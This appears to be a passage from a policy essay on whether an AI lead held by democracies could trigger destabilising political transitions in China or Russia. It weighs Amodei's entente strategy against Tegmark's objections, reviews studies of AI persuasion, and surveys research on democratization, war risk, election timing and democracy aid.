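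The size of the lead matters for more ambitious plans. In the good scenario, China matches the American models of 2028 in 2029 or 2030. Mansfield and Snyder treat a transition as recent for five years, and building strong institutions can take much longer. If an AI lead helped bring about a transition, within two years the country would have AI as capable as the models that had helped, and its politics could still be unstable. This would be true even if the lead kept growing, as Anthropic expects.

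American policy has also focused on staying ahead. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how Washington's concern about the misuse of advanced AI came to center on China, which led to the export controls of October 2022. The main American-led coalition is now Pax Silica, an agreement on supply chains for minerals, chips, computing power and AI models. According to Brookings, a research institute in Washington, it has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union, which joined in June 2026 after France dropped its objections.

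Pax Silica looks a little like the coalition Amodei described, but its members do not have to be democracies, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have both joined. US leadership is also a problem for anyone who wants to use Pax Silica to promote democracy. Leicht wrote in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* that the US government's attempt to "derail if not destroy" a leading American technology company had made observers doubt that the government was fit to lead the world through the coming years of AI progress. Leicht still considers the American project the best realistic option.

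Some strategists want deterrence without a race for dominance. In their RAND report *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that an all-out race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at almost all mental work, would endanger the United States. The race is dangerous because each side may believe that the winner will dominate permanently. They propose making the American AI industry more resilient instead, borrowing from the measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country that can absorb an attack and recover has less reason to strike first. This kind of deterrence can work between equals and does not require either government to change.

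None of these government and think-tank programs names political change inside an autocracy as an aim. Corr's article does, but no government has adopted his plan.

### Tegmark's objection

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who leads a research group on AI safety, attacked the entente strategy in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), within days of Amodei's essay. He thinks everyone will lose control of AI before the strategy gets as far as opening up an autocracy, and he is not worried about what would happen to one afterward.

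Tegmark argues that if the United States and its allies race to build AGI, China will almost certainly race too, and both sides will neglect safety to win. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he calls this a "suicide race" because he expects both sides to lose. Researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so whoever finishes first will have built something that nobody can control.

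He would develop only "tool AI", which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals. Governments would license it much as they license drugs and aircraft. Developers would have to quantify the risk of AGI before building it, as the builders of nuclear reactors must. He thinks China and the United States would each adopt such rules out of self-interest and could then press other countries to do the same.

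In replies to the essay, one reader objected that "tool AI" is just another name for safe AI, so the proposal amounts to saying that people should build AI safely. Another objected that someone could use a harmless assistant to help design a dangerous system. Tegmark answered that good standards would ban assistants with no restrictions. A third reader asked what the United States should do if China plainly refused to cooperate, since the United States would then have to either race or hope that China changed its mind.

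The most useful replies compared the danger of losing control of AI with the danger of permanent autocracy. People who agree about politics can disagree about the entente strategy because they disagree about technology. For example, two people might both think there is a 60% chance of lasting AI-backed autocracy if humans keep control of AI and democracies do nothing special to prevent it, but disagree about how likely humans are to keep control.

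| | Chance of losing control of AI | Chance of lasting autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist about control | 10% | 0.9 × 60% = 54% |
| Pessimist about control | 90% | 0.1 × 60% = 6% |

People who are optimistic about AI's risk to humanity would see the entente strategy as a way to deal with the larger danger, while pessimists would expect it to hasten what they consider the larger danger. Amodei seems closer to the optimists. Corr reports that in 2023 Amodei put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 10 to 25%.

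Tegmark replied that building AGI without a convincing plan to control it would be crazy even for an optimist. He proposed that both countries keep improving the AI they can control, while nuclear weapons deter each from trying to conquer the other. Amodei doubts that nuclear deterrence will hold, because powerful AI might find hidden submarines or disable the satellites that warn of an attack. But Tegmark's rules would forbid AI that powerful until someone showed it was under control, so this worry matters mainly if one side cheats. A bigger gap is that much of the surveillance Amodei fears needs only AI that does what its owner wants, which Tegmark's rules would allow, so they might prevent a catastrophe and still leave every autocrat with better tools.

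Amodei has answered the charge that he is encouraging a race. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that he worries most about the United States and China being neck and neck, because then both would have strong reason to keep pushing ahead. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he adds that a lead of a few years would let democracies slow down slightly and build AI more carefully. He does not see how anyone could persuade autocracies to stop.

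This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because a lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses the extra time for safety, and competing companies may not. In a later essay on policy, Amodei calls for binding regulation and compares AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, much as Tegmark did. He and Tegmark now seem to disagree less about whether to regulate AI than about whether to keep building the most powerful systems in the meantime. Tegmark has since described people in AI safety as increasingly split into two camps, one of which wants to "race to superintelligence safely" because it thinks superintelligence is inevitable.

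### The missing years

The table compares the main texts by their aims and by whether they address the years between autocracy and stable democracy.

| Text | Main aims | Does it address those years? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024 | Lead, deterrence, bargaining, open information | No; he expects gradual change |
| Corr, 2025 | The same, with democracy in China as the goal | No; his plan ends when reformers succeed |
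| Amodei, 2026 | Lead, deterrence, containing and disrupting autocracies | No |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Lead, deterrence, bargaining | No; the Chinese government stays in place |
| Frelinger and Mueller, 2026 | Deterrence through resilience | Not at issue; the strategy concerns rivalry between states |
| Tegmark, 2024 | Safety standards in place of a race | No; existing governments stay in place |

The omission matters most for Amodei's 2024 essay and Corr's article, because both writers hope that autocracies will become democracies. Amodei does discuss the institutions such countries would need, but he has existing democracies in mind. He suggests that AI could make courts more impartial, watch for violations of basic rights, help citizens find common ground and ensure that people receive the public services they are entitled to. He does not suggest offering these tools to a country that has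 just left autocracy, where such institutions are often weak.

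## Would an AI-assisted transition in China or Russia follow the past pattern?

An AI-assisted transition in China or Russia would probably only partly resemble past transitions. Politicians competing for power would have AI tools that nobody had in Chile in 1879 or Yugoslavia in 1990, which could either calm or inflame nationalist politics. China also has a much stronger central government than the states in which Mansfield and Snyder found the greatest danger of war. That would probably protect China if the central government survived the transition, but some ways of using AI against an autocracy would work by destroying the central government's control.

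### AI as a persuader

The best evidence about these tools concerns persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people that compared AI systems with human persuaders, who ranged from ordinary members of the public to world-champion debaters. In three of the experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

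AI moved opinion about 13 points more than the control conversation did. Professional canvassers moved it 6.9 points and elite debaters 8.3, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. The debaters then practiced against the same AI for two sessions, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

AI seems to win by writing far more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When AI was limited to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could hardly tell them apart, as the share of false claims they heard had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had made things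 up.

Mansfield and Snyder blame nationalist myths partly on the lack of an efficient, free marketplace of ideas. But if people respond to the number of claims they hear, open debate and a free press may not do much to correct those myths when an opponent can produce claims without limit.

The same tool can be used to argue for peace. AI persuaded 48% of the people who had opposed a proposal to support it, compared with 24% to 34% for groups of human persuaders. A president like Chile's Pinto, who wanted to avoid a war but faced a hostile press, could use AI to make his case directly to millions of voters. The advantage goes to whoever has the best systems and the widest reach. In a newly opened autocracy, that might be the old elite, if it still owns the networks, or a foreign coalition, which nationalists would accuse of meddling. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the companies that build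 the models could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

### From one conversation to a whole country

Drawing any conclusion about a nation's politics from these experiments means extrapolating well beyond what they measured. The participants were paid volunteers who discussed ordinary policy questions with a stranger, and nobody asked them whether their country should go to war.

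The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Suppose a nationalist party in Marovia got a tenth of all adults to hold one such conversation. If the results carried over exactly, average national opinion would shift by about 1.3 points at first, and about 0.2 points of that shift would remain some months later. That might matter in a very close vote, but it is far too small to amount to war fever. The party could repeat the conversations every week, but its rivals would also have AI, and the experiments do not show whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

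A fourth experiment tested whether AI could change what people do. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. Neither effect was detectable about four and a half months later. Such small donations are also weak evidence about whether AI could persuade people to join a militia or vote for a war party.

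However, nationalist outbidding requires only that a leader fear losing enough voters to a rival, as Pinto did, not that anyone persuade a whole country. A politician who believes his rival's AI can sway voters may take a harder line before it has changed anyone's mind.

### What censorship holds back

The best guide to the other ways AI might affect a transition is how the same tasks worked in earlier transitions. Conclusions drawn this way are inferences rather than findings about AI.

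Amodei and Corr hope that AI will break through censorship, and they mainly have censored criticism of the government in mind. But Chinese censors also hold back nationalists. Mansfield and Snyder write that the party allowed only limited outrage after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after the collision with an American spy plane in 2001. They explain that anger at foreigners can quickly turn into anger at a government that seems too soft on them. Qi (2021) also calls popular nationalism a "double-edged sword" for Beijing, which uses it to justify foreign policy but has to keep it from becoming radical.

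If censorship failed suddenly, liberals and nationalists would both gain, but the nationalists might have a head start because the party has let them speak more freely. Some of the intellectuals who took part in the Tiananmen protests of 1989 helped write a nationalist book, *The China That Can Say No*, a few years later.

Uncensored news can also turn people against a war. During Russia's first war in Chechnya, from 1994 to 1996, independent television showed dead conscripts and ruined cities, and the war became deeply unpopular. When Russia sent its army back in 1999, after bombings in Moscow that the authorities blamed on Chechens, much of the coverage was inflammatory and the war was popular. Russia had private television stations during both wars. Public support differed because of what had just happened and who wanted the war, and a tool for evading censorship would change neither.

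### Surveillance and soldiers

A new government inherits the old one's police. East Germany's reformers abolished the secret police, the Stasi, and citizens later gained the right to read their own files. Russia's leaders broke up and renamed the KGB but kept many of its officers, and a former KGB officer, Vladimir Putin, became president in 2000.

A new Chinese government would inherit far more, including cameras, payment records and message histories that AI can search. It could use them to find people planning a coup or arming a militia, which would help offset the weakness that often leads to civil war. But it could also use them against the opposition. The Stasi needed tens of thousands of employees, many of whom could leak or refuse an order, whereas a small faction might be able to run an AI system. Politicians who expected the winner of the next election to control such a system would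 have more reason to risk a foreign crisis to avoid losing.

Weapons that need fewer soldiers would matter both before and after a transition. In August 1991 communist hard-liners sent tanks into Moscow to stop the Soviet reforms, but officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Armed drones might have carried out the order those officers refused, which is the kind of outcome Amodei fears.

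After a transition, soldiers' deaths are one of the main reasons voters oppose a war. Russian mothers traveled to Chechnya to bring their sons home, and mounting losses helped push President Boris Yeltsin toward the 1996 ceasefire. An elected government that could fight mostly with machines would face less of this pressure. But it would also depend less on generals, whom Mansfield and Snyder count among the groups most likely to promote militarism during a transition, so the overall effect could be to make war either more or less likely.

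### Can AI supply the missing institutions?

AI could help institutions catch up with the demands people make once politics opens up. A new government could use it to draft laws, check voter rolls, collect taxes and look for fraud in public contracts, even if it had few trained officials.

Russia's experience suggests that AI assistance would solve only part of the problem. McFaul and Mendelson listed the remaining problems in Russia's political system some years after the Soviet collapse. Parties, courts and civil society were weak, executives had too much power, business magnates increasingly controlled the media, and the state could not provide basic public goods. AI could help most with public services, but it could do little about a president who preferred to rule without a strong parliament.

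Software for running elections, for example, would not have brought Russia's elections forward in the early 1990s, because Yeltsin delayed them for political reasons. According to The National Interest's *Has Democracy Failed Russia?*, the democrats would probably have won easily if Russia had voted in late 1991. But Yeltsin disagreed with his democratic allies over market reform and a post-Soviet federation, decided to act without them, and put off new elections until December 1993. By then the economy had collapsed and voters partly blamed the democrats. No credible party had emerged even by the end of 1994.

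A vote count also settles an election only if the losers accept it. If the same foreign AI companies that helped open up the country supplied the counting system, a defeated nationalist would have an obvious reason to reject the result.

### A strong center, while it lasts

In Mansfield and Snyder's statistics, the added danger from an incomplete transition disappears once a state scores a little above 5 on the index of domestic concentration. Nobody has published a current score for China, but China has a single ruling party, a leader with few constraints and provinces that answer to Beijing, all of which would tend to raise its score. Its rules for replacing a leader weakened when Xi Jinping had the presidential term limit removed in 2018.

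If China opened up and still scored 7, Mansfield and Snyder's coefficients would give a major power in that position about a 4% chance of entering an external war each year, compared with 8% for a major power with no recent transition. If the score fell to 3, the chance would be about 22%.

These figures are not believable as forecasts. At 8% a year, a major power would have only about a one-in-twenty chance of staying out of war for 35 years, yet China has done so since its border fighting with Vietnam ended around 1990. The figures are more useful for comparison. The same country could become less likely to go to war than before, or several times more likely, depending on what happened to its government during the transition.

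The Polity score would give little warning of this. In 2018, the last year of released data, China scored -7, so a one-point gain would make it a mixed regime and count as an incomplete transition even if the party still ran everything. Russia scored 4, which already made it a mixed regime, so a new opening there would not count as leaving autocracy.

The course of a transition would depend partly on who commands the army. The People's Liberation Army belongs to the Communist Party, not to the Chinese state. If the party led the reform, it could hand command to a new government in stages, but if it collapsed first, commanders would have to decide for themselves whom to obey. Events in Russia in June 2023 showed how quickly command can break down. The Wagner mercenary group, which had fought for Russia in Ukraine, took over a military headquarters in the city of Rostov and drove toward Moscow,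 meeting little resistance on the ground before its leader called off the mutiny.

A coalition that wanted an orderly transition might not be able to get one. It could weaken a ruling party by exposing officials' secrets, turning the police against their superiors or cutting the leadership's communications, but each method could also leave armed men without orders. Offers of benefits and a gradual flow of outside news are less likely to do this, but they also put less pressure on the regime to open up.

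### The Soviet precedent

The closest precedent for a transition in a nuclear-armed great power is the end of the Soviet Union. In the data used in the war studies, Russia in 1991 and 1992 counts as a state with weak institutions that had recently made an incomplete transition, yet it fought no external war in either year. These years are part of the peaceful record since 1945 that Narang and Nelson cite as evidence against the theory.

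Some reasons for the peace were particular to that moment. Yeltsin had won power by leading Russia out of the Soviet Union, so restoring the empire would have undone his own victory. The army was short of money and busy bringing troops home from Eastern Europe. Polls in early 1994 found that Russians wanted their government to protect ethnic Russians in neighboring countries, but not by military intervention.

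The count also leaves out wars elsewhere in the former Soviet Union, including one in Tajikistan that killed tens of thousands of people. In 1992, Russian troops stationed in Moldova intervened on the side of separatists, but the conflict was too small to count as a Russian war. If China's central government lost control, similar fighting might break out in Tibet and Xinjiang, and a count of China's external wars would leave it out too.

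The Soviet collapse created nuclear dangers even without a war. During the August 1991 coup, the plotters cut off Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev's communications, including his link to the system for authorizing a nuclear launch. When the Soviet Union dissolved that December, it left long-range nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Officers moved the shorter-range weapons to Russia by the following spring, but Ukraine did not give up the last of its roughly 1,900 long-range warheads until 1996. An American program named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar paid for much of the work to secure and dismantle the arsenal.

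That operation succeeded because the military chain of command mostly survived the state's collapse and because Russian officers let Americans help them. Such cooperation would be hard to repeat, because generals who believed that the United States had just used AI to bring down their government would have little reason to let American specialists near their warheads.

One success is also weak evidence about the odds of disaster. If each breakup of a nuclear state carried a 20% chance of disaster, the first would still have an 80% chance of avoiding it.

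Russia's later history supports two readings. About a quarter of voters backed Vladimir Zhirinovsky's ultranationalist party in 1993, mainstream politicians adopted some of his themes, and in 1999 the new prime minister, Vladimir Putin, used the second Chechen war to establish himself as Yeltsin's successor. For Mansfield and Snyder, this is the effect of an incomplete transition, even if it takes most of a decade to appear. But Russia invaded Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014 and 2022, after Putin had made elections uncompetitive and taken control of national television. One can blame those wars on the failed democratization or on the autocracy that replaced it. On either reading, a study period that ends in 1992 leaves out the worst consequences.

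A future Russian transition would start from a worse position than the 1991 transition did. Any new government would have to decide what to do about the Ukrainian territory that Russia claims to have annexed. A leader who offered to return it would give his rivals a powerful nationalist issue to use against him.

### China and Taiwan

Taiwan, which governs itself and which Beijing claims as part of China, is the most likely cause of a war during a Chinese transition. Mansfield and Snyder doubted that China could democratize as smoothly as Taiwan had, because China's coast is much richer than its interior, and that party leaders could closely control an aroused public if a half-democratic China faced a crisis over the island. In *Electing to Fight*, they also questioned whether it was wise to urge early elections in China.

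In *Democratization of the People's Republic of China and Military Conflict* (2007), Esteban described how democratization could lead to a crisis over Taiwan. He thought the party's civilian leaders restrained an army and a public that were both more hawkish. The leaders relied on economic growth to stay popular, so they needed good relations with China's trading partners, whereas tension with Taiwan brought the army money and prestige. In 1996, pressure from the army helped replace President Jiang Zemin's conciliatory proposals with missile tests near the island. Esteban argued that elections and a free press would give the hawks new ways to press their case, and that voters might be offended if Taiwan still refused to unify with a democratic China.

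Becoming a full democracy might not end the danger of war. Esteban cites research on disputes in which members of a country's main ethnic group live across the border. Democratic leaders in such disputes had a 14.4% chance of threatening force, compared with 6.5% for other leaders.

One counterargument is that democracy in China would remove one of Taiwan's reasons for refusing unification. In a 2005 survey, only 15.6% of Taiwanese voters supported unification if the two societies remained very different, but 44% did if conditions on both sides became similar. Esteban notes that 44% is still a minority, and that it had fallen from 55%. He favors gradual reform from above, but reports that another scholar, David Bachman, thinks a rapid transition might be safer for Taiwan.

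Part of Esteban's account is out of date. Xi has removed many of the army's most senior commanders, so the army is probably less able to pressure civilian leaders than it was in 1996. But that protection depends on a strong leader, and a transition might leave China without one.

### How hawkish is the Chinese public?

In a survey by the political scientists Adam Liu and Xiaojun Li, just over half of 1,824 mainland Chinese supported a full-scale war to take Taiwan, Wong reported in the South China Morning Post. More than 70% of them rejected an arrangement in which the two sides governed themselves without having to unify, according to *Solving the Taiwan Issue* (2023) from INDSR, a Taiwanese defense institute.

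More recent surveys by the Carter Center and Emory University asked the question the other way round and got less warlike but unstable answers. Taipei Times (2025) covered the earliest, and *Chinese Public Ambivalent on Use of Force Against Taiwan* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) reported two more.

| Survey | Question | Hawkish answer | Dovish answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Li, 2020–21 (Wong) | Do you support a full-scale war to take Taiwan? | 55% | About a third |
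| Published April 2025 (Taipei Times) | Is force wrong under any circumstances? | 24.5% | 55.1% |
| July–August 2025 (Zeller and colleagues) | The same, in slightly different words | 29% | 51% |
| October 2025–January 2026 (Zeller and colleagues) | The same, with different answer options | 45% or 47% (the brief gives both) | 38% |

Opposition to force fell by 13 points in a few months. The change in the answer options may explain some of the drop, but the share of people without a clear view hardly changed. Opinion that shifts this easily gives politicians an opportunity to build support for war. Mansfield and Snyder argue that elites in democratizing states typically start with a public that does not want war and persuade it to support one.

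Public support for force also depends on the provocation. If Taiwan formally declared independence, 32% of respondents would back a full-scale attack, but 81% would back limited operations against offshore islands that Taiwan governs, such as Kinmen and Matsu. Half thought that force would only make the Taiwan issue worse, twice as many as disagreed. A new president could read these results as a mandate for a small war, which Taiwan or the United States might then escalate.

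The people with the most influence in a new democracy may be more hawkish than average. Zeller and colleagues found that 46% of people who had left school after junior high rejected force under any circumstances, compared with 34% of those who had been to college. The richest respondents were the least likely to reject it, though there were few of them. In a 2019 survey described by Qi, support for armed unification was also stronger among educated, well-paid city dwellers and party members.

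The latest survey also found goodwill toward Taiwan. Respondents gave it an average warmth rating of 62 out of 100, and 86% wanted closer cultural ties. Brookings' *Chinese citizens’ affection for Taiwanese may reduce risk of cross-Strait conflict* argues that Beijing may find it hard to turn sympathetic citizens against the Taiwanese, but warns that respondents in China may censor themselves. In The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026), Yawei Liu, who worked on the Carter Center surveys, described the Chinese public as one "that we actually don't know much about".

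All of the survey respondents answered under censorship, with no parties competing for their votes. The surveys show that both nationalist and cautious politicians would find audiences in a more open China.

### A small chance of a nuclear war

Most wars in the historical data could not have become nuclear, so the record is a poor guide to how much harm a war involving China or Russia would do. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that Marovia is a nuclear-armed great power, that a conventional war would kill 500,000 people and that a nuclear war would kill 200 million. If *P* is the chance of a war within ten years and *q* is the chance that the war turns nuclear, the expected number of deaths is

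*P* × [(1 − *q*) × 500,000 + *q* × 200,000,000]

The probabilities in the table are assumptions chosen only to show how the factors combine. The assumption that an orderly transition makes war less likely even within the first ten years is generous to the case for pressure.

| What happens to Marovia | Chance of war (*P*) | Chance that the war turns nuclear (*q*) | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
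| It stays an autocracy | 5% | 2% | 225,000 |
| It has an orderly transition | 4% | 2% | 180,000 |
| It has a transition that breaks the center | 15% | 5% | 1,570,000 |

If Marovia stays an autocracy, its chance of a nuclear war is only one in a thousand (5% × 2%), but nuclear war accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the expected deaths. Small changes in *q* therefore matter more than large changes in how destructive a conventional war would be. This is why the Soviet experience with warheads and command links matters so much here, even though Russia fought no external war at the time.

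A coalition that pressed Marovia to open up would not know which kind of transition would follow. With these numbers, pressure would reduce expected deaths only if the chance of breaking the center was below about 3%. If no war could turn nuclear, that threshold would rise to 9%.

The example leaves out civil war, stolen warheads, the value of freedom and everything after the first ten years. Its result also depends heavily on how dangerous Marovia already is. If the autocracy had a 10% chance of going to war instead of 5%, pressure would reduce expected deaths as long as the chance of breaking the center stayed below about 19%. Two people who agree about the risks of a transition could therefore still disagree about whether to encourage one, because they have different expectations of what the present government will do if it stays in power.

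## Can a transition be made safer, and what does waiting cost?

Working institutions, well-timed elections and guarantees for the people giving up power seem to make a transition safer. Outsiders can provide only some of these, and most take years. Waiting also has a downside if AI is making autocracies harder to change in the meantime.

### Institutions before elections

Mansfield and Snyder want countries to build effective courts, an even-handed administration, organized parties and professional news media before they hold mass elections. Each of these would weaken one of the steps by which they think reform leads to war. Parties give new voters something to join besides a nationalist league, and a professional press can check what politicians say about foreign threats. Fair courts and officials make losing an election less frightening.

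Britain is their best example among the great powers, because it had a legislature, a free press and the rule of law before most people could vote. They also cite South Africa, where the apartheid regime had built such institutions for the white minority and a democratic government could extend them to everyone. Their cautionary case is Burundi, where foreign donors pressed a dictatorship controlled by the Tutsi minority to hold elections in 1993. Within months, ethnic violence had killed more than 100,000 people.

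These cases are less clear-cut than they look. Political violence killed roughly 14,000 South Africans between 1990 and the 1994 election, so that transition was smooth only compared with what people had feared. In Burundi, the killing began after Tutsi soldiers murdered the newly elected Hutu president, and better courts and newspapers might not have stopped those soldiers.

Mansfield and Snyder think a country can build the missing institutions quickly if it is fairly rich and literate, or if an earlier experiment with democracy left something to revive. They put South Korea, Taiwan and much of South America in this group. In poor or ethnically divided countries, or where oil money means the government doesn't depend on taxes, they would begin by reforming the state and the economy while allowing only limited political participation. They also advise foreign governments not to humiliate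 the leaders of a democratizing state, since a leader who has lost face abroad may look for a way to recover it.

### Why would an autocrat build them?

Political scientists debated this advice in the *Journal of Democracy* for much of 2007. Michael McFaul reviewed *Electing to Fight* in *Are New Democracies War-Prone?* (2007), and Thomas Carothers, a democracy-promotion specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, attacked the idea of "sequencing" itself.

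Carothers (2007), in *How Democracies Emerge*, argued that an autocrat has good reasons not to build the institutions on Mansfield and Snyder's list. Judges who can rule against the government, a right to criticize him, and even an efficient civil service with its own authority all threaten his power. Wanting economic growth doesn't force him to build these institutions either, because a country can grow a good deal without much progress toward the rule of law. Delaying democracy until an autocrat has built them may therefore mean delaying it forever. Carothers also thought that advocates of sequencing overestimated how much the United States could influence other societies' decisions about political change.

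He agreed that a country needs a minimally working state with a monopoly of force before it democratizes, but he did not think the state had to be capable and impartial first. He proposed "gradualism", which introduces political competition a little at a time rather than holding elections everywhere at once. In a closed autocracy, outsiders would press for local elections and for legal room for civic groups, political associations and independent media. Where some competition already exists, they would try to make it more meaningful. He accepted that some countries can move straight to free elections and that others show no sign of opening.

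Carothers's objection is more persuasive about courts than about administration. The autocrats who ruled South Korea and Taiwan built capable civil services because they needed them to run the economy. Taiwan supports both sides of the argument, since its rulers also allowed local elections from about 1950, almost four decades before they lifted martial law. But local elections don't always lead to wider ones. China has held village elections since the late 1980s, and the party has never extended them to the provinces or the national government.

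If Baliga and colleagues are right that half-democracy itself is dangerous, gradualism also prolongs the risk by keeping a country in the middle of the Polity scale for longer. If Mansfield and Snyder are right, speed matters less than the condition of the country's institutions when it stops being an autocracy. On either view, the safest gradual steps are probably those a country takes while it is still an autocracy.

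In their reply, *Exchange*, Mansfield and Snyder (2007) pointed out that states with a functioning bureaucracy and the elements of a sound legal system have often democratized peacefully. They added that democratizing in the wrong order does harm beyond the first round of bloodshed, because it mobilizes illiberal groups that can block democracy for a long time. In a debate at the Carnegie Endowment (2007), Snyder had concluded that the United States should give elections less priority. Carothers (2007), in *The Debate on “Sequencing”*, answered that Mansfield and Snyder had misdescribed his position and had not addressed his central point. He was right that they had not addressed it. Good institutions make a transition safer, but that is no reason to expect a dictator to create them.

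In *How Democracy Was Born*, Berman (2007) objected that hardly any country has followed the order Mansfield and Snyder recommend. France declared a republic with universal suffrage in 1793, executed 20,000 to 40,000 people in the Terror, and was a military dictatorship by 1799. It tried again in 1848. The new government killed about 4,500 people while putting down a workers' revolt, and a coup ended the republic three years later. In 1871 the suppression of the Paris Commune killed another 20,000 people. Yet the failures changed what people would accept. The king who returned in 1814, for example, had to rule with a constitution and a parliament.

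Berman's history suggests that countries rarely build institutions before they democratize, but it doesn't show that democratizing first is safe. She says some German conservatives before 1914 welcomed risky military adventures as a way to head off democracy, which is close to Mansfield and Snyder's account. France's eighty years of failed attempts at democracy also took place before nuclear weapons existed, so none of them could have ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

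Outsiders also can't avoid the problem by hurrying a country to full democracy. They can't choose where a transition stops, and Ward and Gleditsch found that very rapid change carried its own risks.

### When to hold the first election

The best evidence on timing comes from countries that have just had a civil war. *Time to Kill* (Brancati and Snyder 2013; early version 2011) covers every election that followed a civil war between 1945 and 2008. It uses matching and finds that early elections substantially raised the risk of renewed fighting.

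Right after a war, the strongest political organizations are usually the armies that fought it. Their leaders become candidates and keep their wartime followers. Losing candidates can go back to fighting, and winners may govern so unfairly that they provoke a new rebellion. Brancati and Snyder found that early elections were less dangerous after a decisive victory, or where peacekeepers were present and the fighters had disbanded. A stronger bureaucracy, better public order and less corruption in the year of the vote also helped. Power-sharing reassured both sides at first, but it could cause trouble later by keeping the old combatants in office.

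They found no consistent difference between countries that began with local elections and those that began with national ones. This doesn't support the hope that local elections are a safe way to practice, though it doesn't refute Carothers, who had autocracies in mind rather than countries recovering from war.

A country that holds its first election five years after a war has already made it through the years when wars most often resume. Late elections may therefore look safer partly because only the more stable countries stay at peace long enough to hold them, and matching may not fully correct for this.

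*Why do countries relapse into war?* gives nearly the opposite result. It reports that having held nationwide elections within the past five years cuts the risk of relapse by about 56%, and that each year of delay raises it by 6%. If that increase compounds, a five-year delay makes another war about a third more likely. Selection could explain some of this result too, since governments that expect trouble tend to postpone elections. The two findings are hard to reconcile fully, and neither justifies a fixed waiting period. The conditions that Brancati and Snyder list, above all whether the armies have disbanded, are probably a better guide to when to hold elections than the number of years since the war.

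Outsiders often push for elections too soon. Brancati and Snyder (2011) observe in *Rushing to the Polls* that since the Cold War, foreign mediators have increasingly brokered settlements and then pressed for elections while institutions were still weak. The same mediators have sometimes helped prevent a return to war.

### Aid to new democracies

Foreign governments can also pay to strengthen institutions while a transition is under way. Savun and Tirone, in *Foreign Aid, Democratization, and Civil Conflict* (2011), studied countries eligible for development aid from 1990 to 2003. They counted only aid meant for democracy, such as money to train judges and legislators, support civic groups or run elections. Over this period, the number of countries receiving such aid rose from 30 to 134, and the American aid agency USAID's annual spending on it rose from $121 million to $722 million.

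"Foreign Aid, Democratization, and Civil Conflict" (Savun and Tirone, 2011) found that democratizing countries that received a lot of democracy aid were less likely to have a civil conflict than those that received little or none. It argues that aid makes the promises between political groups easier to believe. In Ghana, foreign donors gave about $12 million to the electoral commission and helped with voter education before the 1996 election, which made it harder for anyone to claim that the government had rigged the result. In Indonesia after Suharto, the new government gave strong powers to local administrations, and USAID helped train the officials who would use them.

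Simply comparing countries that receive more aid with those that receive less could mislead, because donors may prefer countries that are already calm. Savun and Tirone therefore used an instrumental-variables method. This method uses changes in aid caused by something other than conditions in the receiving country, such as a donor's own finances, to test whether conflict changes with aid. It works only if that outside cause affects conflict through aid alone.

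They also measure peace over a short period. They say a country moved toward democracy without much civil conflict if it had no conflict with 25 or more battle deaths during the transition or the four years after it. Their examples include Kenya and Burkina Faso. More than a thousand Kenyans died in the violence that followed the election of December 2007, and Burkina Faso has since had a major insurgency and two coups in a single year. Aid may have delayed some conflicts instead of preventing them, though a delay of several years still has some value.

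A later study, Braithwaite and Licht's *The Effect of Civil Society Organizations and Democratization Aid on Civil War Onset* (2020), also uses instrumental variables and finds that the effect of aid depends on the strength of civic groups. According to Peace Science Digest's summary, *The Status of Civil Society Influences Whether Democracy Aid Spurs Civil War*, aid makes violence more likely where these groups are weak, either because the state has repressed or excluded them or because they don't trust its promises of reform. Aid has much less effect on the risk where they are strong and protected. Civic groups are weakest in closed autocracies, so aid that helped Ghana might do harm in a country that had only just stopped arresting activists.

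### Regional organizations and safe exits

Jon Pevehouse found in *Democracy from Above* (2005) that autocracies were more likely to democratize, and new democracies more likely to survive, if they belonged to regional organizations whose other members were mostly democratic. He drew on case studies and statistics on the later twentieth century. Membership can reassure business owners and officers that a new government won't ruin them, and it increases the penalties for a coup. In 1996 Paraguay's army chief, Lino Oviedo, defied the president's order to resign. Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay, Paraguay's partners in the trade bloc Mercosur, made clear that they would not accept a coup, and he backed down.

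Pevehouse studied whether democracy survives, not whether it prevents war. His evidence bears on war only if Mansfield and Snyder are right that stalled and failed transitions are the dangerous ones. Organizations of democracies also tend to admit countries that were likely to succeed anyway. China has no nearby equivalent of the European Union to join.

Guarantees for the outgoing elite most directly address the fear that drives old rulers to nationalism in Mansfield and Snyder's theory. Such bargains are common. Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo found that more than two-thirds of the countries that became democracies after the Second World War did so under constitutions written by the outgoing regime. Chile's constitution let Augusto Pinochet remain commander of the army until 1998, eight years after he gave up the presidency. South Africa's negotiators promised the white minority's main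 party a share of power for five years and protected civil servants' jobs.

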